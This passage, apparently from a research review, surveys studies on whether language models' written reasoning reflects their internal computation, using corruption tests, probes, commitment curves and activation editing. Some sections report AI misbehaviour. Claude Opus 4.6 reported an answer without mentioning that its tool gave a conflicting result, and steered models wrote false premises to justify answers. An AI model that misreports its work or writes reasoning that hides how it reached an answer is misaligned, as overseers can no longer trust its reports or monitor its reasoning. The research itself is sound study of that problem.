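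Changing numbers at random shows that a model depends on the text, but not that it uses a particular step as written. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) predicted a specific new answer for each change. They gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of facts about invented names and had them follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the result of each step.

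Suppose Dax's friend is Wug and Wug's rival is Fep, so the rival of Dax's friend is Fep. If the first step is changed from Wug to Zorp, the model should look up Zorp's rival and give that name. Because the names are invented, the answer can't come from the model's training data.

The researchers made each change in two ways. In the text test, they replaced the name in the written step with another and let the model continue. In the activation test, they left the name in place but replaced the activations at that position with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. They counted the model as relying on a step if it gave the predicted answer after the change.

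In Qwen3-4B, the text test produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and the activation test in 76.9%. Inserting activations at random positions produced it in only 11.3%. Changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact it was based on.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often a model's answer depends on its written steps. On matched cases, text editing gave a rate 11 percentage points higher than the activation test overall, and 20 points higher on the two-step problems. But the activation test could understate the rate. They made the replacement at layer 8, so later positions could still get the original name from the layers below. They also had to cut some replacements short because the two names had different numbers of tokens.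 The true rate could lie between the two results.

By either measure, most of Qwen3-4B's written steps influenced the answer in the predicted way. Its activation result stayed between 75 and 79% for chains of two to six steps. For Qwen3-1.7B, the result was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. The researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly in the required format, so the smaller model often wrote a correct chain of steps, but the activation test did not show that it used them. They compared only two models from one family, too few to establish that larger models use their written steps more.

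### Copying the last stated answer

The main objection to corruption tests is that a model may copy an answer from the text. Worked solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads this line doesn't need the steps above it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that corruption tests on such solutions mostly find where the answer is written, not which steps the model uses to calculate it.

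Garcia divided solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, changing numbers and arithmetic signs, before asking Qwen 2.5-3B for the answer. Corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. The large drop seems to have depended on the final answer line. When Garcia removed that line and repeated the test on 300 problems, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third had the largest effect, a drop of about 6 points.

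In a second experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line independently. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer in the following share of cases:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The model hardly needed correct steps when the answer line was correct. Correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line was wrong, so the model didn't ignore them completely. Garcia also removed the answer line, and the model answered 58% of problems correctly from the steps, compared with 6% from the question alone. The model can use the steps, but it often follows a stated answer instead.

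When Garcia added a line giving a wrong answer to solutions that Qwen 2.5-3B had written itself, the model followed that line 69% of the time, similar to the 63% for solutions from the dataset. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header before the question.

Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. With the same format, the rate fell to 6% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 1% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Other factors also matter, since two other 14-billion-parameter models followed the wrong answer 30% and 48% of the time. Garcia tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the objection is strongest for studies of small models.

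When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27% even on uncorrupted solutions. Some of this drop may reflect a real dependence on the stated answer, but the drop makes the two versions hard to compare. On the 76 problems the model solved in both versions, corrupting the last third of the solution reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points with the answer line and 11 points without it. The pattern is the same, though these are selected problems.

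Garcia also presents the first experiment as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' protocol that reaches a different conclusion once the answer line is removed. But in the original corruption test, the model rewrote all the text after the mistake, including any statement of the answer, so it had no old answer line to copy. The objection applies mainly to studies that corrupt part of a finished solution and keep the rest.

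Copying could explain only part of the name-chain result. The last step of each chain contains the final answer, so after a change to that step, the model could produce the predicted answer by copying it. Last steps make up about a quarter of the total. Even if every change to a last step produced the predicted answer, about two-thirds of the changes to earlier steps must have done so too for Qwen3-4B to reach 76.9%. After a change to an earlier step, the model still had to look up at least one more fact, so it couldn't reach the predicted answer just by copying the changed name.

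Copying could explain more of the result for the commitment boundary, which may often be the sentence where the model first writes its answer. If researchers cut the text anywhere after that sentence, the model could copy the answer, so later steps would seem unimportant. Changing numbers up to the boundary could also alter the written answer, which would help explain why those changes did more damage.

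### Written and internal carries in Olmo-3-7B

Dalton compared what a model writes about carries with what researchers can find in its activations. The study used three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The first had learned from example answers, the second had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the last had gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

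Probes could read the carries, though not very accurately. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, probes for the carry into a column were right 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, the probes' accuracy had fallen to 57% and 61%.

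Dalton's attempts to swap the carry inside the network rarely produced the predicted answer. In 2345 + 1237 = 3582, for example, the units column carries a 1 into the tens, so successfully swapping that 1 for a 0 would change the answer to 3572.

Even the better method, trained on 1,024 pairs of sums, succeeded on only one of 64 new pairs (1.6%) in the early version and eight (12.5%) in the final one. It swapped a part of the activations that covered about half of the dimensions at the chosen layer, so changing too little there doesn't explain the failures. In the early version, it left the other digits unchanged in only 62.5% of cases. Pushing the activations along the direction that a probe used to read the carry had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.

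The written carry may explain some of these failures. The text in the swapping test included the worked calculation for each earlier column and stated the incoming carry just before the tested column. Dalton changed activations at one point but left this text in place, so the model could still get the original carry from it. The low success rates therefore don't show that the model ignores carries. They are consistent with the model relying on the written carry, though other explanations are possible.

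Dalton tested the written carries more directly with attention suppression. After the final version of the model wrote out its reasoning for four-digit sums, Dalton blocked its access to a step that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)". This changed the digit in that column about as often as blocking a random step did.

However, the step before it usually stated the same carry. When Dalton blocked both steps, the final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking two random steps lowered it to 78.6%. The early version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% for random steps. A test that removed one sentence at a time would have missed this effect, just as removing duplicate parts one at a time hid their role in the small arithmetic networks.

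This is good evidence that the model uses the written carry steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the carry itself, because blocking both steps also changed digits in other columns and sometimes prevented the model from finishing. The experiment used at most 51 problems. On the narrower measure of whether the digit in the affected column changed, only the final version showed a clear difference from random steps.

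A further experiment kept the written reasoning fixed and measured how much blocking each step changed the model's predictions for later text. In the final version, the effect averaged 1.42 nats (a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities) on the next step and 0.02 nats on steps at least eleven places later. Most of the direct influence was therefore on nearby steps, but an early step can still affect the answer by changing the next step, which changes the one after it.

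Steps that applied a carry had more influence in the middle and final versions than in the early one. Restatements of the problem and formatting had little influence in any version. But the middle version was the least accurate of the three when it reasoned in writing, so a model can be sensitive to the text without using it well.

Dalton also swapped reasoning between the early and final versions on 100 sums of two- and four-digit numbers. With the early version's reasoning, the early version answered 89% correctly and the final version 91%. With the final version's reasoning, the early version answered 96% correctly and the final version 95%. Accuracy depended more on the quality of the text than on which version read it.

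Ten of the sums provided a stricter test because both versions could answer them correctly without written reasoning, but the early version's reasoning led to a wrong answer. After reading that reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten, and the final version repeated it on seven. The models could have copied some of these answers, since a completed calculation may already contain the wrong answer. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculate from the reasoning, check their work against it or extract an answer from it.

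### When written steps affect the answer

A model can use written steps that it doesn't need, but Qwen 2.5 models usually needed theirs on GSM8K. Garcia had two of these models write their own solutions and stopped them after each step. After the first step, the 3-billion-parameter model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7-billion-parameter model only 4.1%. The smaller model's overall accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full solution. Probes can sometimes find an answer in a model's activations before the model can give it, but these models had to write more steps before they could answer.

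Without written steps, the early and final versions of Olmo correctly answered 99% and 98% of the 100 sums used in the swapping experiment. But when Dalton gave them two-thirds of a written calculation and then forced an answer, they got only 17 to 22% right. With the complete calculation, they got 89 to 96% right. The drop shows that written steps can strongly affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't need them. It doesn't show that the models had lost the ability to find the answer, since an unfinished calculation may push a model towards giving a partial result.

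Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning shows whether a model needs the text, but not whether it uses the text when it is present. Written steps are most likely to affect the answer when they contain an intermediate result that later steps build on and that the model can't easily get elsewhere. A step has less effect when an adjacent step contains the same information. Steps written after the answer is settled usually have little effect unless they introduce a mistake.

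*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a recommendation that fits this. It suggests thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, rather than as a full account of how a model reached its answer. Written reasoning can be essential to an answer and still leave out a hint that influenced it.

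If a model writes down a carried 1 and a later forward pass uses it to calculate the tens digit, "I carried the 1" is accurate, even if the network found 6 + 9 with a lookup feature and has no internal carry. Claude wrote no steps before answering 95, so its claim to have carried the 1 is true only if the carry happened inside the network.

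## Reading the answer from internal states while the reasoning is written

Researchers can cut a model's reasoning short to see what it would answer if it had to stop there. They can also estimate that answer from the model's activations and compare the estimate with the text. If the estimate is already option B while the model is still comparing four options in the text, the text may give a wrong impression of how the model reaches its answer.

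### Commitment curves

A commitment curve shows how strongly a model favours an answer at each step of its reasoning. Researchers can draw one by training a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, or by using the logit lens, which applies the network's last stage to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens they favour. They can check both methods by forcing the model to answer at each step, as in the truncation experiments. To find out what the text has revealed by each step, they search it for the answer or ask a second language model to read it.

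In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, comparing a probe, forced answers and a second model. Probes that used activations from one token at a time did little better than guessing, so they used one that combines activations from all the tokens so far. The second model was given only the text and could reply that the text had not yet indicated an answer.

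On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the second model caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. In DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the second model's accuracy was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker in gpt-oss-120b, where the differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

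When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the reasoning began and never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in. On a question about Python, the probe also reached 90% for one option, but it switched to another at step 38, when the text noted a difference between two versions of the language.

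In 215 of 522 responses to MMLU-Redux questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. However, the difference is only about twofold, and they found no consistent link between the timing of these steps and shifts in the probe.

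Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for the answer. It could still be true, since a person who checks a correct first guess also ends up with the same answer. The statement "I need to recall the term" is more doubtful, but the model could have preferred B early and still had something left to recall.

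### Comparing the curve with the text at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made this comparison for nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science. After each step, they used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if it was above 30%. They counted the text as having arrived once the correct answer had appeared in it. Their measure is

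agreement = steps where the curve and the text match / all steps

Agreement averaged 61.9%. It ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on general knowledge.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a physics question whose correct answer was option B, 1.58 m/s. The probability of B stayed at 0.89 or higher for 15 steps, while the written calculation gave 0.5 m/s. Llama then wrote that its result matched none of the options. Li and colleagues say that the model "knows" the answer while its visible reasoning computes a different value.

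The curve shows only a preference for the letter B. Llama could have recognised the right option or guessed it, and nothing indicates that it had calculated 1.58 by another route. The written steps may also be an accurate record of a failed calculation that ran alongside this preference. Li and colleagues tested in four other models whether removing the direction for the answer token changed whether the model was right. Removing it did so in at most 10% of cases on GPQA-Diamond, the source of the physics question. The largest effect was 55%, on 20 planning problems. Some of those replies collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may be general damage.

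The agreement figure also has a weakness, because it tracks the correct answer rather than the one the model eventually gives. If a model never finds the correct answer, the curve and the text can match at every step because neither reaches it. Llama's agreement on GPQA-Diamond was 78%, although it answered no questions correctly in a sample of 40.

Li and colleagues classified 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", meaning steps where the curve and the text disagree and the probability hardly changes. The label does not mean that the text is false. They interpret most of these steps as text written after the model has settled on an answer. In 314 responses, the favoured answer never changed during such steps, but this is nearly guaranteed because they selected the steps for their lack of change. About 85% of the steps also came from responses that did not meet the study's own test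 for settling early, which requires the curve to reach the answer at least two steps before the text does. A replacement experiment supports the interpretation better. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

Another of their examples suggests that the curve may follow the wording of the answer. Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum value of an expression. When it wrote an inequality showing that the value was at least 16, the probability of the correct answer was still 0. The probability jumped to 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

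### A decision or the next word

Just before a model writes an option, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that option. A probe could detect this even if the model mentions the option only to reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the final answer.

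In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% expected from guessing among the wrong candidates. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, a final-answer probe was still at chance, but one token before, it reached 85.7%. Without the next-candidate probe for comparison, that rise could look like the point at which the model decided on its answer.

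Han and colleagues found the reverse order when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and the probe could often predict it before the text had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't just detecting which option was right. These results support the finding that models can favour an answer early on such questions. Han and colleagues could not establish why the order reversed, because the model, task, probe and token positions had all changed.

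Changing the activations can show whether an early signal affects what the model writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning, and that pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer. When pushed towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes wrote false premises that supported it, sometimes true premises that didn't support it, and often false premises that didn't support it either. A forum post on Gemma-2 9B, *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, also describes invented facts. These experiments show that the direction can influence both the answer and the reasoning, though a strong push may give it more influence than it normally has.

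An early signal also doesn't mean the model could already give the answer. Carries could be read early in Olmo-3-7B, but the answers Dalton forced from the model usually became reliably correct only near the end of the written calculation.

### Computed values and copied input

Probes for intermediate results have a further problem, because the activations also contain traces of the question. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) studied this with minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token. Merin took a set of school maths problems and made ten versions of each, changing only the last digit of one number. Subtracting the average activations of the ten versions from those of each version removes everything they have in common, so whatever remains must come from the digit.

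At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on these differences identified the digit 79 to 88% of the time on average in three models, and over 90% of the time in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 12 to 27% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Even with about 45,000 training questions, the ordinary probe reached at most 52%. A researcher relying on it could have wrongly concluded that the digit wasn't present in the model's internal states.

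A probe can also seem to find a value that the network never computed. Every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including a colour word and a number that had nothing to do with the problem. The probe may therefore be calculating the value from copies of the input. A carry is easy to calculate this way. If the activations contain suitable copies of the 6 and the 9, a linear probe can add them and compare the total with ten.

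A probe can also find a value at a token where the model doesn't use it. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". At the last token, the probe, a simple classifier, identified the unnamed country 92 to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Replacing all the activations there with those from a prompt about another country didn't affect the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. But at the city's token, replacing only the part that represented the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

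Merin proposes three tests for whether a model's activations contain a computed value rather than only copies of the inputs. A probe should read the value better than copies of the inputs alone would allow. The value in the activations should change accordingly when the problem changes from addition to subtraction. Replacing the value, after removing any part that overlaps with the copied inputs, should change the output.

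Merin applied these tests to two-step problems such as b = 2 + 3, a = 1 + b, which Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without writing any steps. A probe read b at the end of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But the answer did not depend on the activations there. Merin also replaced all the activations at the five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. This produced the answer expected from a changed b in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the token for one of the original digits. The model apparently didn't carry b forward on its own. In a version where the two problems had different answers, the replacement produced the expected answer in 8% of pairs, so the model may have carried some information forward weakly. When the model wrote out its steps, the tests could not show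 whether it had computed b beforehand.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. Natural language autoencoders instead produce a written description of an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from copies of the Claude model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

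error = |original activations − recreated activations|²

The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers started by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The recreated activations captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the originals after training on the summaries alone, and 60 to 80% after the full training.

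This objective rewards descriptions that are useful for reconstruction, whether or not they are true. To test whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the output, the researchers reused the couplet about the carrot with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations at that token. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

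The added activations might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions to Claude included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. However, Claude's original tendency to give even numbers varied with small details of the prompt.

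The method also revealed a misleading report by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The method's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, as a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

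The researchers needed the graph because the descriptions often contain false details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Claims are more reliable when they are about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about Claude's thinking this way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may also infer things that the activations don't contain.

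This limits its use for checking a claim such as "I carried the 1". The method describes what the activations represent at one point, not the procedure that connects one point to the next. A verbalizer might mention carrying because explanations of addition usually do, which is the same problem as with Claude's own account. Failure to mention a carry would also be weak evidence. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a study of a related tool, reports that general-purpose models trained to answer questions about activations mostly missed early answers that purpose-built probes could read. The computation required is another obstacle, since a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines.

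### The argument that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should look for a model's reasoning in its activations by default and treat the written steps as only a partial view of it. Two rival hypotheses are that the reasoning happens mainly in the text itself, and that reasoning helps mostly because it gives the model more computation, whatever form this takes. On some tasks, for example, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the written steps.

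Wang's case for latent reasoning rests on answers that appear early in the activations, on experiments that improve reasoning by altering activations, and on models trained to reason without words. Wang gives less weight to probe results than to interventions. The thesis is about what drives the answer, so it doesn't settle whether the text is accurate, because written steps could correctly describe reasoning that happens in the activations.

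Most existing studies can't separate the three hypotheses, because asking a model to reason in writing changes its text, its activations and the amount of computation all at once. Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions:

- the model as it is
- a change to the meaning of a relevant written step
- a control with the same amount of text but without that meaning
- a targeted change to the activations
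- a sham change to the activations
- extra computation with neither kind of change

The text hypothesis gains support if changing the meaning of a step alters the answer and the control does not. Comparing the targeted and sham changes tests the latent hypothesis in the same way. If extra computation alone produces most of the gains, both hypotheses lose much of their support. Researchers would also track whether commitment to an answer follows the text or appears earlier in the activations. The name-chain experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane comes close to the text part of this design. In that experiment, changing a written name usually changed the answer in the predicted way.

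Wang ran similar comparisons on three models, using the best method of each type with the same amount of compute. Methods that worked on activations did best on school maths problems, by 1.9 percentage points. Methods that worked on the text did best on questions that required the model to follow a written search plan, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. No type was clearly best on programming. Wang therefore defends latent reasoning as a starting assumption for ordinary tasks, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

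## Models that explain a procedure correctly and carry it out wrongly

Models can explain a procedure correctly and then get the answer wrong. *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared such models to a careless student who knows the method but makes mistakes in the calculation. One of its examples was the answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite failure when it added 36 and 59 correctly but gave a wrong account of how it did so.

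A model can explain a procedure correctly and carry it out wrongly without misdescribing its own computation. "Line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right" is a correct instruction whether or not the model follows it. It is a self-description only if the model presents it as the method it used. But if models often fail to follow procedures they can state, a correct explanation is weak evidence of how they reach their answers.

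### Comparing 9.9 with 9.11

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude reasoned that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports 9.9 instead. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the correct result is −0.79. GPT-4o brought up software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

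When asked how to compare decimals, both models gave correct instructions. Claude used the same two numbers as its example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

Zhang presents these replies as examples, not error rates. Models' answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In a small test by the software vendor 16x Eval, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered the decimal question correctly. Asked which *version* is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9, while Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11 but treated the version numbers as decimals in its explanation. No known study has tested the leading models of late 2026 on the decimal question, so these results cover only models from 2024 and 2025.

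### The claim of separate pathways

Zhang argues that models develop one pathway for describing procedures and another for carrying them out, and compares this to split-brain patients. The theoretical argument has three parts:

- A model learns what a token means from every context it appears in, so "9.11" keeps associations that have nothing to do with arithmetic. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".
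- MLPs can't multiply exactly, so training makes them memorise results.
- Next-token training treats an explanation of multiplication and a finished calculation as two texts to continue, and nothing makes the first guide the second.

The first part could help explain this particular error, but it doesn't require separate pathways. The second part rests on a proof about MLPs that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces, whereas multiplication is curved, so they can't match it exactly over an unlimited range. Comparing two numbers is different, because it requires only the sign of their difference:

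9.9 − 9.11 = 0.79

Subtraction is linear, so the proof doesn't apply to the decimal comparison. Zhang also acknowledges that the analysis may not hold for other activation functions, and LLaMA 2 uses one of those.

Zhang's own multiplication tests count against a strong version of the third part. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to multiply two five-digit numbers directly, it got 10.5% of the problems right. When the prompt broke the calculation into steps, it got all 20 right. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from none to 19 out of 20, but GPT-4o solved only one. With ten-digit numbers, all three models failed every problem. Claude and Gemini got at least 95% of the individual steps right but made errors when adding up the results. Written instructions can therefore guide a model's calculation, at least up to a certain level of difficulty.

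Zhang looked for these pathways by giving LLaMA2-7B-chat 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: instructions, an equation and a sentence stating the result. The model's representations of the instructions clustered separately from those of the other two forms. But the instructions also differed in wording and content, which could produce separate clusters even if the model used the same pathway for explaining and calculating. The equations already contained their answers, so the model wasn't calculating anything. Zhang did not intervene on the activations, and LLaMA 2 is not one of the models that failed the decimal comparison.

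The replies alone don't show whether success and failure come from different pathways, because a single pathway could produce both, depending on what the model has already written. In its worked example, Claude rewrote 9.9 as 9.90, so later forward passes could compare 90 with 11. A model that answers immediately has no such written step to use.

### Inside the decimal error

Tokenization is a common explanation for the error. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", then compare the 11 with the 9. Tokenization may contribute, but it doesn't explain why a model can get the same comparison right in one format and wrong in another.

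Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model was always wrong in a question-and-answer format and always right in a plainer format. Replacing the layer 10 attention output in the failing run with the output from the successful run corrected the answer, and the reverse swap produced the error. About 80% of the active features at that layer were the same in both formats, but some were more strongly active in the failing one.

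This suggests that the format changes how the model uses shared parts, rather than switching it between two separate circuits. Both formats ask for an answer, so the experiment doesn't test explaining against calculating, but it shows that a model can fail at a numerical comparison it is able to make. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but the evidence is narrower than that number implies. The settings made the model pick its most likely token every time, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. Only two of five pairs of numbers clearly produced the error, and the swap corrected it for only one of those two.

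Models may also represent a number as separate digits instead of as a single magnitude. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one arithmetic task were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that stored only the magnitude would more often be off by a small amount.

Evidence also suggests that models represent the sizes of numbers but don't always use that information. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes identified the larger number 94 to 99% of the time in seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number. The researchers didn't alter the size information inside the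 models to test whether the models used it.

Further training on these questions raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so their architecture did not prevent them from answering correctly. GPT-4.1, which is larger, got 94% right without that training.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested the gap between explaining and applying on a wider range of concepts. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if a person could answer them all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

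Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing them. Their reported failure rate for recognising examples was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, which means they were wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

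In a second test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. Scores ranged from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, o3-mini 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still apply a concept wrongly.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they did not measure how often people make them. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the difficulty of the tasks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

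*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found a similar gap in a game about competition between firms. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in a little over a quarter of 135 cases but played it in only one. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and under one of five conditions it described and played the right strategy equally often, each in 25.9% of cases. But the reported figures imply that in 14.8% of cases it described the strategy correctly and played it wrongly, and in another 14.8% it did the reverse.

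### Procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, put the whole procedure in the prompt, so the models didn't need to remember or work out the rule. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every later step combines two earlier values:

S3 = S1 + S2

S4 = S3 − S2

If the inputs are 8 and 7, S3 is 15 and S4 is 8. The researchers varied the number of steps (from 5 to 95), the operations and how far back a step's values could come from. They tested 15 open models on 55,000 problems.

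| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of 15 models | 63% | 20% |
| Share of steps completed before the first error, in 10 models that usually showed their steps | 89% | 28% |
| First errors caused by losing track, such as using the wrong value or skipping a step | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Wrong answers that were missing or unreadable | 28.8% | 43.1% |

A steep decline is not surprising, because small error rates add up over many steps. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing 95 steps without a mistake would be

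0.99⁹⁵ ≈ 0.38

So failing a long procedure doesn't show that a model has misunderstood it.

The models' average accuracy over all the problems ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 60.0% for gpt-oss-120b. On a simpler set of 2,000 addition and mixed problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.8% right and Qwen3-4B about 28%. Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial frontier models, so the averages are weak evidence of how the best systems would perform.

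Some of the difficulty came from the size of the numbers, because repeated multiplication produced results as large as 10¹⁹⁰. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% on the shortest problems to 34% on the longest. The prompt was also ambiguous, because it asked the models to show every step but output only the answer.

Models most clearly stated a procedure without carrying it out when they copied the steps but left out the values. Nearly half of Mistral's replies with the right number of labelled steps gave values for fewer than half of those steps. Across all models, only 36.9% of replies with the right number of steps had every step correct.

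Barman and colleagues tested whether stating the rule helps. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive. In one version, they told it to scan from left to right and switch its answer to false at the first counterexample. The instruction improved accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

### A correct count and a wrong final answer

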